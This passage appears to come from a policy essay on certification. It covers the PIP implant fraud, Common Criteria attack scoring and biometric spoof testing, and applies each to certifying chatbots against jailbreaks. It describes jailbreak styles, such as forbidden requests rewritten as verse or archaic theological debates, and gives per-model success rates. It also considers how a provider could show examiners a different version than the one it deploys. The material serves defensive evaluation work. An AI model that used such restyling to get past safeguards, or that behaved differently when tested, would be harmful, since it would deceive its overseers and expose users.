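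Under either draft, a notified body could have to assess the robustness of a face recognition system, but not of the program that ranks job applications. However, if that program's provider had relied on the benchmark alone, an authority that found the program favoured legal prose would have no presumption of conformity to rebut.

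## Medical devices: what a notified body examines and what it can miss

A notified body's examination helps only if it covers the part of the product that goes wrong. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with the CE marking under a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. The paperwork described an approved medical gel, but PIP filled many of the implants with industrial silicone, which cost far less. Reuters reports that PIP sold implants around the world for almost two decades before investigators discovered the substitution. Most estimates put the number of women who received PIP implants between 300,000 and 400,000.

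### What TÜV Rheinland examined

Under the directive that applied at the time, a notified body had two main tasks for the riskiest devices. It reviewed the design dossier, which describes what the device consists of and why it should be safe. It also audited the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for buying materials, making the product and checking the result.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It did not inspect PIP's business records or have any implants tested. PIP's founder later told French police that staff hid the unapproved gel before the auditors came. TÜV Rheinland maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). Three years later it called the fraud "undetectable" (Medical Xpress, 2018).

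That may be true for an auditor who announces visits in advance and reads what the manufacturer provides. But two fairly simple checks could have exposed PIP.

One check is to compare gel purchases with implant production. Suppose each implant takes 300 grams of gel and the factory makes 10,000 implants a year, so it needs 3,000 kg (invented numbers). If the approved supplier's invoices for the year add up to 1,000 kg, about two thirds of the implants must contain something else.

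The other check is to test finished implants. If half of them contain the wrong gel, the chance that five picked at random all contain the right one is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Even a sample this small would usually reveal substitution on this scale, provided the laboratory can tell the two gels apart and the manufacturer does not choose the samples.

### When a notified body has to look

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the French authorities discovered that PIP had used industrial silicone. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

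The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), usually called *Schmitt*, held that under the old directive a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. But if evidence indicated that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations, including checking whether the certificate could remain valid.

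This rule is somewhat circular. The invoices were the evidence that should have prompted a closer look, but TÜV Rheinland had no duty to read them unless it already suspected something, so a fraudster who left no other trace would never trigger that duty.

The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left the conditions for liability to national law. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, describe this as sending the question back to the national courts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim four months after that ruling.

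French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A lower court found it liable in 2013, and an appeals court cleared it in 2015. In October 2018, France's highest court overturned the 2015 ruling and held that TÜV Rheinland's obligations required it to check the implants, Reuters reported. In a separate case, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff. Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants* describes that action as covering 20,000 victims in 14 countries.

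In February 2021 an appeals court awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the judges found that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between how much gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and how many implants it made. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) summarises two further rulings from 2024, which confirmed that a certifier can be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect. These rulings seem to go further than *Schmitt* on unannounced inspections.

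### What the EU changed

The Medical Devices Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, made several of the missing checks compulsory. During an unannounced audit, the notified body must test a sample from the devices or from production and compare it with the approved documentation. It can also test devices taken from the market. Either check would probably have caught PIP.

The regulation also requires more evidence after sale. Manufacturers must keep collecting clinical data on their devices and summarise what they learn in periodic safety reports, at least once a year for the riskiest class. An unusual number of ruptured implants could then reveal a problem even if nobody suspected the gel.

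Notified bodies now face stricter checks. Before a member state designates one, a joint team with experts from the Commission and other countries assesses it.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing some of these rules. The right-hand column below comes from its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

| Check | Current rules | Commission proposal |
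|---|---|---|
| Regular audits | At least once a year | Every two years where the absence of safety issues justifies it; remote audits possible |
| Unannounced audits | At least once every five years | Only "for-cause" |
| Product files of medium-risk devices | Sampled before certification and during surveillance | One representative file at the start, no systematic review afterwards |
| Certificates | Expire after five years at most | No maximum validity; periodic reviews according to risk |
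| Oversight of notified bodies | Full reassessment every five years | Joint teams monitor them at least every two years |

### Whether the reforms worked

The evidence that the reforms made devices safer is thin. The Commission's evaluation found that stricter rules had strengthened the system and that benefits for patients were "materialising", but also that incomplete or unevenly assessed clinical evidence makes it harder to show that the regulation meets its safety objectives. Team-NB's *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026) also credits the rules with better quality and clinical evidence, but Team-NB is the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, and its members did much of the work that the paper praises.

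It would be more useful to know how many serious faults unannounced audits have uncovered. The Commission's explanatory memorandum does not give this number, although it proposes to end these audits as a routine practice. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, which it considered neither necessary nor appropriate. In an accompanying staff document, it estimates savings of more than €3 billion a year from the measures it could quantify.

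The drawbacks of the reforms are easier to see. Very few notified bodies were designated when the regulation took effect, which created bottlenecks. By December 2025 there were 51 for medical devices and 19 for diagnostic tests. In surveys, the wait for a certificate is commonly 13 to 18 months. Lawmakers feared shortages, so they extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028. The evaluation found that some innovative and niche products had become harder to get. Reduced availability is also a safety problem, because patients can't benefit from withdrawn devices.

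### The revision under negotiation

Team-NB (2026) told the Commission in April that the proposal amounts to a "cumulative and systematic reduction" of preventive safeguards. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) replies that simpler rules and patient safety are compatible if oversight is smarter.

Team-NB's *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (2026) is a compromise in which every manufacturer would start under close surveillance. After three years without a serious incident, major fault or other warning sign, a manufacturer would move to a medium level, and after six such years to a reduced level. A new problem could return it to close surveillance immediately. Warning signs would include credible information from patients, doctors or people who learned of a problem through their work.

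This is a sensible way to use scarce auditors, but PIP might have qualified for the reduced level. A company that hides its fraud has a clean record, and PIP kept TÜV Rheinland's approval for more than a decade. The scheme could catch such a company only if the reduced level still included some surprise visits and product tests, however rare. Team-NB keeps both as part of surveillance, and their frequency depends on the level.

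The European Parliament's health committee voted on the revision in early December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, criticised the reduction in independent checks and the exemptions from the AI Act.

The Commission wants to move medical devices to a different section of the AI Act's list of regulated products. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the robustness requirements in Article 15, would then no longer apply directly to medical devices. They would bind manufacturers only as far as the Commission wrote them into the device rules.

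### An X-ray program at a new hospital

Suppose a company wants to sell a program that checks chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. Under the current device rules, a notified body generally has to assess diagnostic software of this kind, though the Commission's proposal would lower the risk class of some software. The program may work well on images from the hospitals that helped develop it and worse elsewhere, because the scanners and patients differ.

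The regulation requires evidence that the manufacturer has validated the software "as used in the finished device", including every hardware configuration named in the product information. Notified bodies in Germany also drew up a questionnaire for AI devices, which Team-NB later adopted. For the X-ray program, an examiner would typically want to know:

- which patients, types of scanner and hospital departments the program is for
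- where the training and test images came from, who labelled them, and how the company kept the two sets apart
- how accurate the program is for each hospital, scanner type and patient group
- how it performs at hospitals that contributed no training images
- how the company will notice a drop in performance after sale.

The fourth item is external validation. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed why it matters in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, a study of a research model rather than a certified product. They used 158,323 X-rays from three American institutions and measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

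The researchers trained one version on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) together. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana University, which had supplied no training data. The share of pairs it ranked wrongly rose from about 7% to 18.5%. Indiana had only about 40 images with pneumonia, so its figure is uncertain, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 0.885.

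Part of the explanation is that the model could recognise where an image came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking the images by source alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861. In a separate test, a network correctly identified the institution for more than 99.9% of images. This shortcut raised the model's score at the two familiar institutions but didn't help in Indiana.

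Performance does not always fall at a new site. Models trained on data from one large institution did worse at the other but about as well in Indiana as at their own. An examiner therefore can't predict the drop from the internal score and has to ask for the external one.

The 0.931 was measured on new images from the same hospitals as the training images. Many people would accept this as a fair test because the model had not been trained on the test images. Similarly, the hidden AILuminate requests are new but written in a familiar style.

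External validation covers only the sites chosen for it. The regulation doesn't specify how many hospitals are enough or how large a drop in performance is acceptable, so two notified bodies could reasonably demand different evidence for the same program. The Commission's evaluation found that notified bodies apply the rules inconsistently.

### The objection that the client pays

PIP chose TÜV Rheinland and paid for its services. A manufacturer that finds one notified body too strict can apply to another, so each body has a commercial reason to be lenient. The Parliament's inquiry into car emissions raised a similar concern about technical services.

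The PIP case is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because PIP deceived its auditor and no court needed to find that the auditor deliberately ignored problems. But the old directive already allowed unannounced visits and product tests, and TÜV Rheinland used neither in ten years. An examiner paid by its client has most reason to skip optional checks, since they annoy the client. Making them compulsory reduces this problem, because a client can't avoid them by switching to another notified body.

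Fees also give notified bodies a reason to want more auditing in general. In July 2026 they published an open letter against largely ending unannounced production checks. The TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a press release about the letter, warns of danger to both patients and the bodies' own economic base. The PIP case suggests that the bodies are right about the checks, despite their financial interest.

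There is still a decent case for private assessors. A public authority would need the same specialists in implants, scanners and software, and the EU has struggled to find enough of them even with 51 notified bodies. Courts can also make private bodies pay for their mistakes. The 2021 ruling was worth at least €39 million (13,000 × €3,000), which should make any certifier more careful. However, it came 11 years after the fraud became public, and a manager deciding whether to risk losing a client this year may not think that far ahead.

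The Commission's proposal would let the Commission set the level and structure of notified bodies' fees. That could stop the bodies competing on price, but they could still compete by being lenient. A&O Shearman, a law firm, notes that a separate draft regulation would impose maximum timelines on assessments. Manufacturers need the predictability, but a deadline also makes it harder for an examiner to investigate a suspected problem.

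Private assessment seems workable for checks like the gel test. It is riskier for testing an AI system against attacks, because an examiner who stops after an hour can truthfully report that no attack they tried worked, and the client will be happy with that result.

### The version tested and the version sold

PIP's approved design may have been perfectly good. TÜV Rheinland's certificate was worthless to many patients because they received a different product.

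An AI provider can make the same kind of switch without manufacturing anything, and often without intending to deceive. The program that ranks job applications might send each letter to another company's language model, and that company might replace the model overnight. Even an update from the same developer can change how well a model resists attacks. In Franco's tests, persuasive rewrites worked far more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, though the attacking model was also newer, which may explain some of the difference. A certificate based on tests of Fable 5 could mislead a customer who receives Fable 5.1.

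The version tested must therefore be the version deployed. For a language model, the version includes the model itself, the instructions the provider adds to each request, the filters and the settings. The provider can record a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes. These fingerprints identify what the examiner tested, as the design dossier identified the approved gel, but they don't prove that the deployed system uses the same files.

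To check that, an examiner can open an ordinary customer account without telling the provider and repeat part of the test, which is equivalent to taking an implant off the shelf. Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so the examiner should compare failure rates rather than single answers. The account needs to look ordinary because a provider that recognised it could serve the approved version only to the examiner, just as Volkswagen's software used its clean settings when it detected an emissions test.

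Updates also fix faults, so the product should not be frozen permanently. The Commission's proposal for medical devices would have notified bodies distinguish between changes that need no notice, those that need notice but no approval, and those that need approval first. For the X-ray program, a new colour scheme would need no notice, while use on children would need approval. Where appropriate, the manufacturer and the notified body would agree on a "predetermined change control plan". Such a plan might let the company retrain the model on images from a new scanner if the model still passes an agreed test at outside hospitals.

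The plan is harder to write when people attack the system, because a small update can create a weakness that the agreed test doesn't cover. For a chatbot, the safer rule would be to retest after every change to the model or its filters, with some attacks not in the original assessment.

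## Security products: rating the effort an attack needs

A report that no attack worked means little unless the reader knows how hard the examiner tried. Security certification therefore rates the effort an attack needs. The certificate for a bank card's chip states how strong an attacker the chip should withstand, and the laboratory checks that claim by scoring the time, skill and equipment each successful attack needs.

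The method comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of hardware and software. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (European Commission, 2024) sets up an EU scheme based on this standard, the EUCC, which has applied since February 2025. Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro (2026) describe the EUCC as the first cybersecurity certification scheme the EU adopted. The scheme does not allow self-assessment. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and a certification body decides whether to issue the certificate.

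### From the claim to the certificate

Suppose a company makes a bank card whose chip holds a secret key for approving payments. Anyone who extracts the key can clone the card. The evaluation has four stages:

1. The company writes a security target, which sets out what the card protects, against which threats and under what conditions. It can draft its own or follow a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a whole category of products.
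2. An evaluator at the laboratory searches for weaknesses in research papers, conference proceedings, the card's design documents and, where necessary, its source code.
3. The evaluator devises penetration tests, which are attacks on the suspected weaknesses, and carries them out.
4. The certification body checks that the laboratory's report matches the evidence and that the laboratory applied the method correctly. If so, it issues the certificate and a public report.

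The third stage is a form of adaptive testing, because the evaluator can add unplanned attacks when a result looks odd. The Commission's reviewers want tests in the AI standards to be reproducible, and adaptive tests may still meet that requirement if they are well recorded. *CEM:2022* (2022), the Common Criteria's evaluation method, calls for records detailed enough that another evaluator can repeat each test and get an equivalent result. A second laboratory can then check an attack that the first one found, even if it might not have thought of that attack itself.

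Eurosmart (2019), a smart-card industry group, contrasts this expert work with "push-button" testing, in which a tool runs a prepared set of tests, and accepts that both have uses. A safety benchmark for language models is a push-button test.

### Scoring an attack

The method has five levels of vulnerability analysis, called AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The company chooses the level it wants to claim, and the cheapest successful attack determines whether the product reaches it. The bands differ between ordinary products and smart cards:

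| Cheapest successful attack, ordinary products | Cheapest successful attack, smart cards | Highest level the product can claim | Attacker it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 points | 0–15 points | None | None rated |
| 10–13 | 16–20 | 1 or 2 | Basic |
| 14–19 | 21–24 | 3 | Enhanced-basic |
| 20–24 | 25–30 | 4 | Moderate |
| 25 or more | 31 or more | 5 | High |

Levels 1 and 2 assume the same attacker, but level 2 requires a more thorough search for weaknesses. Under the EUCC, these two levels count as "substantial" assurance and the other three as "high".

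Smart cards have their own scoring rules in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency. These rules score an attack in two phases and add the points. Identification means working out the attack and writing instructions for it. Exploitation means following those instructions to attack another card. The main ratings are:

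| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5 |
| Access, in number of cards | Under 10: 0/0; under 30: 1/2; under 100: 2/4; over 100: 3/6 |
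| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke types 7/8 |

An attack that relies on special test cards, with some protections switched off, earns up to 9 more points in the identification phase.

In an invented example, it takes three weeks for an expert to work out an attack on the bank card, using documents that the company shares only under a confidentiality agreement, 12 cards and specialised equipment. Identification scores 3 + 5 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 14. In two days, a proficient technician can then follow the instructions and extract the key from a stolen card with similar equipment, which scores 4 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 10. The total is 24, so the card can claim level 3 at most. If the company claimed level 5, the card fails, however many other attacks it withstood.

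The scores are less exact than they look. The Common Criteria method describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and possibly in need of adjustment for particular technologies. Evaluators often estimate the exploitation phase instead of carrying it out in full. The developer can also challenge a score, and has a reason to if its card is one point short. If the two sides can't agree, the certification body decides.

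ENISA also says that testing a new chip from scratch at level 5 should take about three person-months, and that a laboratory that departs from this figure has to explain why. The certification body would probably not accept a very short evaluation.

### Keeping the list of attacks current

The Common Criteria contain a method for finding and scoring attacks, but the list of current attacks on smart cards is in ENISA's document. Its public version only outlines nine groups of attacks, from physical tampering to software attacks. Evaluators must consider at least these and are encouraged to look for others. Certification bodies hold the detailed descriptions and examples of scores. Keeping these out of the public version partly solves the problem that attackers can read a published standard.

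To change the list, experts from manufacturers, laboratories and certification bodies revise the document, and a group of national authorities endorses it. The Commission then adds the new version to an annex of the EUCC regulation. Version 2 dates from February 2025 and did not require a change to the Common Criteria. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made it binding for evaluations that began on or after 29 December.

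Ten months is much faster than usual for a European standard, but slow compared with the spread of a new jailbreak. Version 2 is also a weak test of the process, because it mainly clarified rules on confidential information. However, evaluators don't have to wait for the official list, since they must search public sources anyway. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, calls for a new search of vulnerability databases if the last one is at least 30 days old when the final report is ready.

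Scores can also fall as attacks get older, so a card can lose its rating without changing. Under ENISA's rules, the effort of inventing an attack stops counting after a date that the certification body sets. Equipment ratings depend partly on price, with tools under €10,000 counting as standard. ENISA expects to revise these ratings as tools get cheaper.

### How a certificate ends

An EUCC certificate normally lasts at most five years. If the threats change before then, the laboratory can reassess the unchanged card, concentrating on the vulnerability analysis. If the card passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. National authorities check a sample of at least 4% of certificates each year.

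When somebody reports a possible weakness, the company must analyse its impact and, where applicable, score the attack. There are three possible outcomes:

- The attack needs more effort than the certified level covers. The weakness is "residual", so the certificate stands and the company keeps monitoring the weakness.
- The attack needs less effort, but the company can repair the card. It proposes a fix, and the certification body reviews the certificate.
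- The attack needs less effort and no repair is possible. The certification body withdraws the certificate.

The body can also suspend a certificate, normally for up to 42 days. Withdrawing a certificate doesn't remove cards from people's wallets, but the company must immediately stop advertising the card as certified.

### A flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) revealed a flaw in the cryptographic software of security chips made by the German manufacturer Infineon. An attacker with the right equipment and a few minutes of physical access could take measurements that exposed a secret key. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey, a small device that people use to log in to online accounts. The stolen key would let an attacker clone the device. According to his company, NinjaLab, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations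 at the highest level.

These evaluations took place before the EUCC applied, under older schemes that used the same standard. They were probably not 80 independent searches, because when a product contains a chip that already has a certificate, the evaluator relies on the earlier results. ENISA's current rules forbid using special test samples to repeat the chip's evaluation. Reuse saves a lot of work, but one laboratory's oversight can carry over into dozens of certificates.

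The BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, certifies many of Infineon's chips. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that the BSI issued three new certificates for security chips with repaired software, because the affected products met the criteria only after the update. *Zertifizierte Produkte*, the BSI's list of certified products, dates two of these certificates to October 2024, five to six weeks after Roche's paper. The BSI was still analysing other products when heise online asked.

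In January 2025 gematik, Germany's digital health agency, revoked its approval of health professionals' identity cards that used the affected chips, according to heise online's *Digital Health*. The cards were then to be blocked in stages. The BSI had already said that German identity documents did not use the vulnerable combination of chip and software, as heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports.

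This is an embarrassing record for the highest level of testing, and an outside researcher found what the laboratories had missed. Still, the attack required physical access, expensive equipment and considerable skill, and NinjaLab advised people to keep using their YubiKeys. The flaw also took 14 years to find, unlike one that anyone can find in an afternoon. Once Roche published his work, a public body had to decide which certificates were still valid, and it could demand a new evaluation of the repaired chips. By contrast, a developer whose model fails against prompts written in verse can leave its old benchmark score on its website.

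### A request in verse on the same scale

An evaluator could score an attack on a chatbot in the same way. Consider two attacks. In the first, a user with no special skills asks another language model to put a forbidden request into verse, which takes a few minutes. In the second (invented), an expert spends three months finding a prompt that makes a chatbot answer forbidden requests, then posts it online for anyone to copy. The table scores both on the general scale and on the smart-card scale, with the points for identification and exploitation added together:

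| Factor | Verse, general scale | Verse, smart-card scale | Expert's prompt, general scale | Expert's prompt, smart-card scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Expertise | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 0 | 3 | 16 | 13 |
| Highest level the chatbot can claim | None | None | 3 | None |

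A chatbot that fails when a request is put into verse doesn't qualify for any level of resistance on either scale. The Common Criteria method has a comparable example, in which an attacker guesses a four-digit access code. With 5,026 possible codes and 60 guesses allowed an hour, the attack takes about 42 hours on average. This attack scores 1 point, well below the lowest level, and rewriting a request in verse is much quicker.

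The two scales rate the expert's prompt differently because the smart-card rules give separate scores for finding an attack and for repeating it. Once the prompt is online, repeating the attack takes almost no effort. The smart-card approach fits chatbots better because a prompt is even easier to copy than an attack on a chip.

The general scale also gives too much credit for detecting attackers. If the provider was likely to detect the expert during those three months, access would score 10 points instead of 0, the total would be 26, and the chatbot could claim level 5. Detection deserves some credit, but it provides little protection once a working prompt is public. Language models would need their own table, as smart cards have.

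It would also need a definition of success. Extracting a card's key is a clear success, but a language model may answer some harmful requests and refuse others. If a single unsafe answer counted as success, all 25 models in the poetry study would fail. This would be technically accurate but useless to a buyer, because Claude Haiku 4.5 would get the same result as Qwen3 Max, which gave about 90 times as many unsafe answers to requests in verse.

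A security target could instead specify that no attack scoring under 10 points gets unsafe answers to more than 1% of requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 would meet this limit on requests written in verse, but Qwen3 Max would not. An evaluator who found no serious problem with verse could still test other styles that need as little effort, and Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably fail on the literary and scholarly rewrites from the later study.

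The Common Criteria are more cautious than those studies in that an evaluator has to consider how hard it is to turn a result into a useful attack. The evaluator would therefore have to discount answers that comply with a request but are no use to an attacker, which could improve some of the models' results.

### Cost, speed and the choice of claim

Three person-months of expert attacks would be a heavy burden for a small company selling a program that ranks job applications. Cost is a strong reason not to require level 5 for every product, but a weak reason to skip a check for attacks that need almost no effort. A language model can write the restyled requests, and testing a chatbot doesn't destroy expensive samples. If a product fails this check, the laboratory can stop before the more expensive work begins.

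Evaluations can also take too long for a fast-moving market. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes EN 17640, a European standard that estimates the work for each task so that a scheme can fix the total time in advance. The standard still uses attack potential. The evaluator may run out of time before finding the best attack, but every product gets the same known amount of testing.

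A more serious objection is that the company controls the security target. A chatbot provider could leave harmful requests out of it. The certificate would be accurate, and the AI Act's presumption for certified cybersecurity would not extend to such requests, but many customers would misunderstand what the certificate covers.

The EUCC offers two remedies. The first is disclosure. ENISA publishes the security target with the certificate, and since the December 2025 amendment the certification report must describe any threats relevant to users that the product does not counter. This helps buyers who read the documents carefully. The second remedy, requiring a protection profile, would also help other buyers, because the company could no longer choose the threats. A profile for chatbots could list restyled requests as a threat that every certified product must withstand. Under the EUCC, a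 public body must certify each profile, or a national authority must approve its certification in advance, so a provider couldn't certify a convenient profile on its own.

Effort ratings can also form part of a product standard. iTeh Standards' *prEN 50764:2026* (2026) describes a draft European standard for smart-card platforms under the Cyber Resilience Act. The draft uses levels 4 and 5 of the vulnerability analysis, so the format of a European standard does not prevent the drafters of the AI standards from doing something similar.

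### Products that change every month

The EUCC requires products sold under a certificate to be "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated. This suits chips, which change slowly. According to its list, the BSI issued the sixth version of the certificate for one Infineon chip family in October 2024. It issued the seventh about 18 months later, in April 2026 (BSI, 2026). A chatbot provider might replace its model several times in that period.

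Under the scheme, the certification body can record a change without issuing a new certificate if the change does not reduce the assurance that the certificate expresses. If the change might reduce that assurance, the laboratory has to evaluate the product again, reusing earlier results that still apply. A new language model would almost always need this re-evaluation.

If the laboratory has already assessed the company's procedure for issuing updates, the company can release a fix for a critical weakness immediately and send it to the laboratory within five working days. A chatbot provider could use the same arrangement to add a filter against a new attack. Waiting for approval would leave users exposed to a known problem, but a rushed filter may block harmless requests or miss slight variations of the attack.

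A five-year certificate makes little sense for a model that changes monthly. The certificate could expire when the provider replaces the model, and the laboratory could repeat the attacks that need the least effort before certifying the new one. This would catch a model that fails against restyled requests, but searches that need more effort would lag behind the model's releases, so a claim to withstand skilled attackers would often be out of date.

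## Biometric systems: reporting the worst kind of attack

A Common Criteria rating depends on the attack that works with the least effort. Laboratories that test face and fingerprint systems against fakes also measure how often each kind of fake works. They report the highest success rate because an average could obscure a fake that gets through if most others are easily detected.

### Two error rates

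Suppose a phone unlocks when its owner looks at the camera. A thief might hold up a printed photograph, play a video of the owner on a tablet or wear a paper mask. *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), part 3 of the ISO/IEC 30107 series, calls these presentation attacks because the thief presents something to the sensor. Fakes made by the same method form one "species", so paper masks of ten different people count as one species and silicone masks as another.

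The standard defines two error rates for the part of the system that detects fakes. The first is the share of fakes of kind s that it takes for real:

APCER(s) = fakes of kind s taken for real / all presentations of fakes of kind s

The second is the share of genuine users that it takes for fakes:

BPCER = genuine presentations taken for fakes / all genuine presentations

The laboratory groups the fakes by how much effort they need. Within each group, the headline figure is the rate for the most successful kind:

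worst APCER = the maximum of APCER(s) over all tested kinds s

This is the worst-case rate W(T) again, with each kind of fake as one set of inputs.

An example in the standard shows why the average detection rate isn't enough. Two systems each face ten kinds of fake, with 100 presentations of each kind. The first system detects every fake of nine kinds and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The second detects 85% of every kind. The worst APCER is 100% for the first system and 15% for the second. ISO/IEC considers the first system worse for security despite its better average, because an attacker who learns about the tenth kind can get in every time. The first system would be better only if something else kept attackers from using that kind, such as a guard who would notice a mask.

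### How laboratories choose the fakes

The standard covers methods and reporting, so certification programmes set their own pass levels. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) contains the rules of an industry group that promotes logging in without passwords. One programme covers sensors that unlock a device, and another covers remote identity checks, in which software compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. In both, an accredited laboratory tests the fakes in five steps:

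1. It chooses six simple kinds of fake, which a layman could make within a day, and eight harder kinds, which take some skill and up to a week. For faces, a printed photograph is simple and a paper mask is harder. Four of the harder kinds must target the product's own technology.
2. It makes one fake of each kind for each of 15 volunteers, or 210 fakes in all.
3. It checks that the fakes are good enough, for instance by using them to fool a system that has no detection of fakes.
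4. It presents each fake ten times, which gives 150 trials for each kind and 2,100 in total.
5. It calculates a separate rate for each kind.

FIDO measures the complete system, so a fake succeeds only if it also matches the volunteer's face or fingerprint. The laboratory separately measures how often genuine users fail to get in. These are the limits:

| Programme | Fakes accepted, each kind | Fakes accepted, all kinds together | Genuine users rejected |
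|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a device, lower levels | 15% (22 of 150) | No limit | 7% or 5% |
| Unlocking a device, higher levels | 7% (10 of 150) | No limit | 7% or 5% |
| Remote face checks | 7% (10 of 150) | 4% (84 of 2,100) | 7% or 5% |

The two limits for remote face checks catch different faults. A system that accepts 75 of the 150 fakes of one kind and no others has an overall rate of 3.6% (75 of 2,100), so it meets the overall limit but fails the limit for a single kind. A system that accepts 10 of the 150 fakes of every kind has an overall rate of 6.7%, so it fails the overall limit but meets the limit for each kind.

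Even 7% is not very strict, because FIDO lets a user of a remote face check try five times. If each attempt has an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker gets in with probability 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. Earlier rules were looser. A draft from January 2018 would have let one simple kind of attack and one harder kind succeed almost half the time.

Fourteen kinds may also be less varied than they sound. FIDO counts photographs from two models of printer as two kinds, and does the same for gelatin fingers made to two recipes. A laboratory could in theory fill all six simple places with photographs from different printers, although FIDO's secretariat reviews the choice. A standard for language models would need a similar review. Without one, a provider could test prompts written as sonnets, limericks and ballads and count them as three attack families.

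A more serious weakness is that the laboratory must send the vendor its recipes "well in advance of testing", so the vendor can prepare for exactly those fakes.

ISO/IEC warns that error rates may not be reproducible between laboratories, because they depend on the tester's experience and resources. The Commission's reviewers of the AI standards would presumably object to this. FIDO has its secretariat check that different laboratories use roughly equivalent fakes, which makes the tests comparable without requiring every laboratory to use the same fourteen.

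### The same rule for restyled requests

The choice between an average and a worst rate matters even more for language models. Galisai and colleagues found attack success rates of 3.84% on the original requests and 55.14% on the rewritten ones. Suppose a test set contains 95% original requests and 5% rewritten ones, spread over the five styles as in the study. The average is

0.95 × 3.84% + 0.05 × 55.14% = 6.4%

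This is below FIDO's 7% limit. But the worst attack family, in which the model has to settle a theological debate written in archaic language, has a rate of 64.7%, more than nine times the limit. (These rates pool 31 models, whereas a certificate would use the rates for one product.)

A test designer can also lower the average by rewriting fewer requests, without making any model safer. If only 1% of the requests are rewritten, the average falls to 4.4%, while the worst-family rate stays at 64.7%. Even an average over the rewritten requests alone would understate the problem, because it includes the weakest style, a stream-of-consciousness memoir, which succeeded 36.8% of the time.

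Worst-family reporting also requires more rewritten requests. In a set of 1,000 requests with the 95% to 5% mix, only 50 are rewritten, about ten in each style. Ten answers are too few to give a useful rate, so a standard would have to set a minimum number of requests for each family, as FIDO does for each kind of fake. This should be affordable, because a rewritten request costs far less than a mask.

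The check on the quality of fakes would also be worth copying. A laboratory could send each rewritten request to a model without safeguards and discard the request if the answer is harmless. This would partly answer the objection that rewriting can change what a request means.

### Harmless requests wrongly refused

A phone that never unlocks accepts no fakes, and a chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. The rate for genuine users exists to expose such systems, and language models need a counterpart:

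wrong refusal rate = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests sent

Galisai and colleagues note that some existing benchmarks mix harmless and harmful requests for this purpose, but their own results cover only harmful ones. Wrong refusals are common enough to matter. In the *Door-in-the-Face* study, Claude Opus 5 and its filter rejected almost a quarter of the harmless requests, although that set was designed to be difficult.

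The harmless requests should come in the same styles as the attacks. Suppose a provider adds a filter that blocks anything resembling a medieval theological debate. The filter removes the worst attack family from the provider's results, but it also blocks harmless requests from theology students. A test that used only harmless requests in plain prose would miss this. FIDO similarly requires genuine users to vary conditions such as lighting, pose and expression between attempts.

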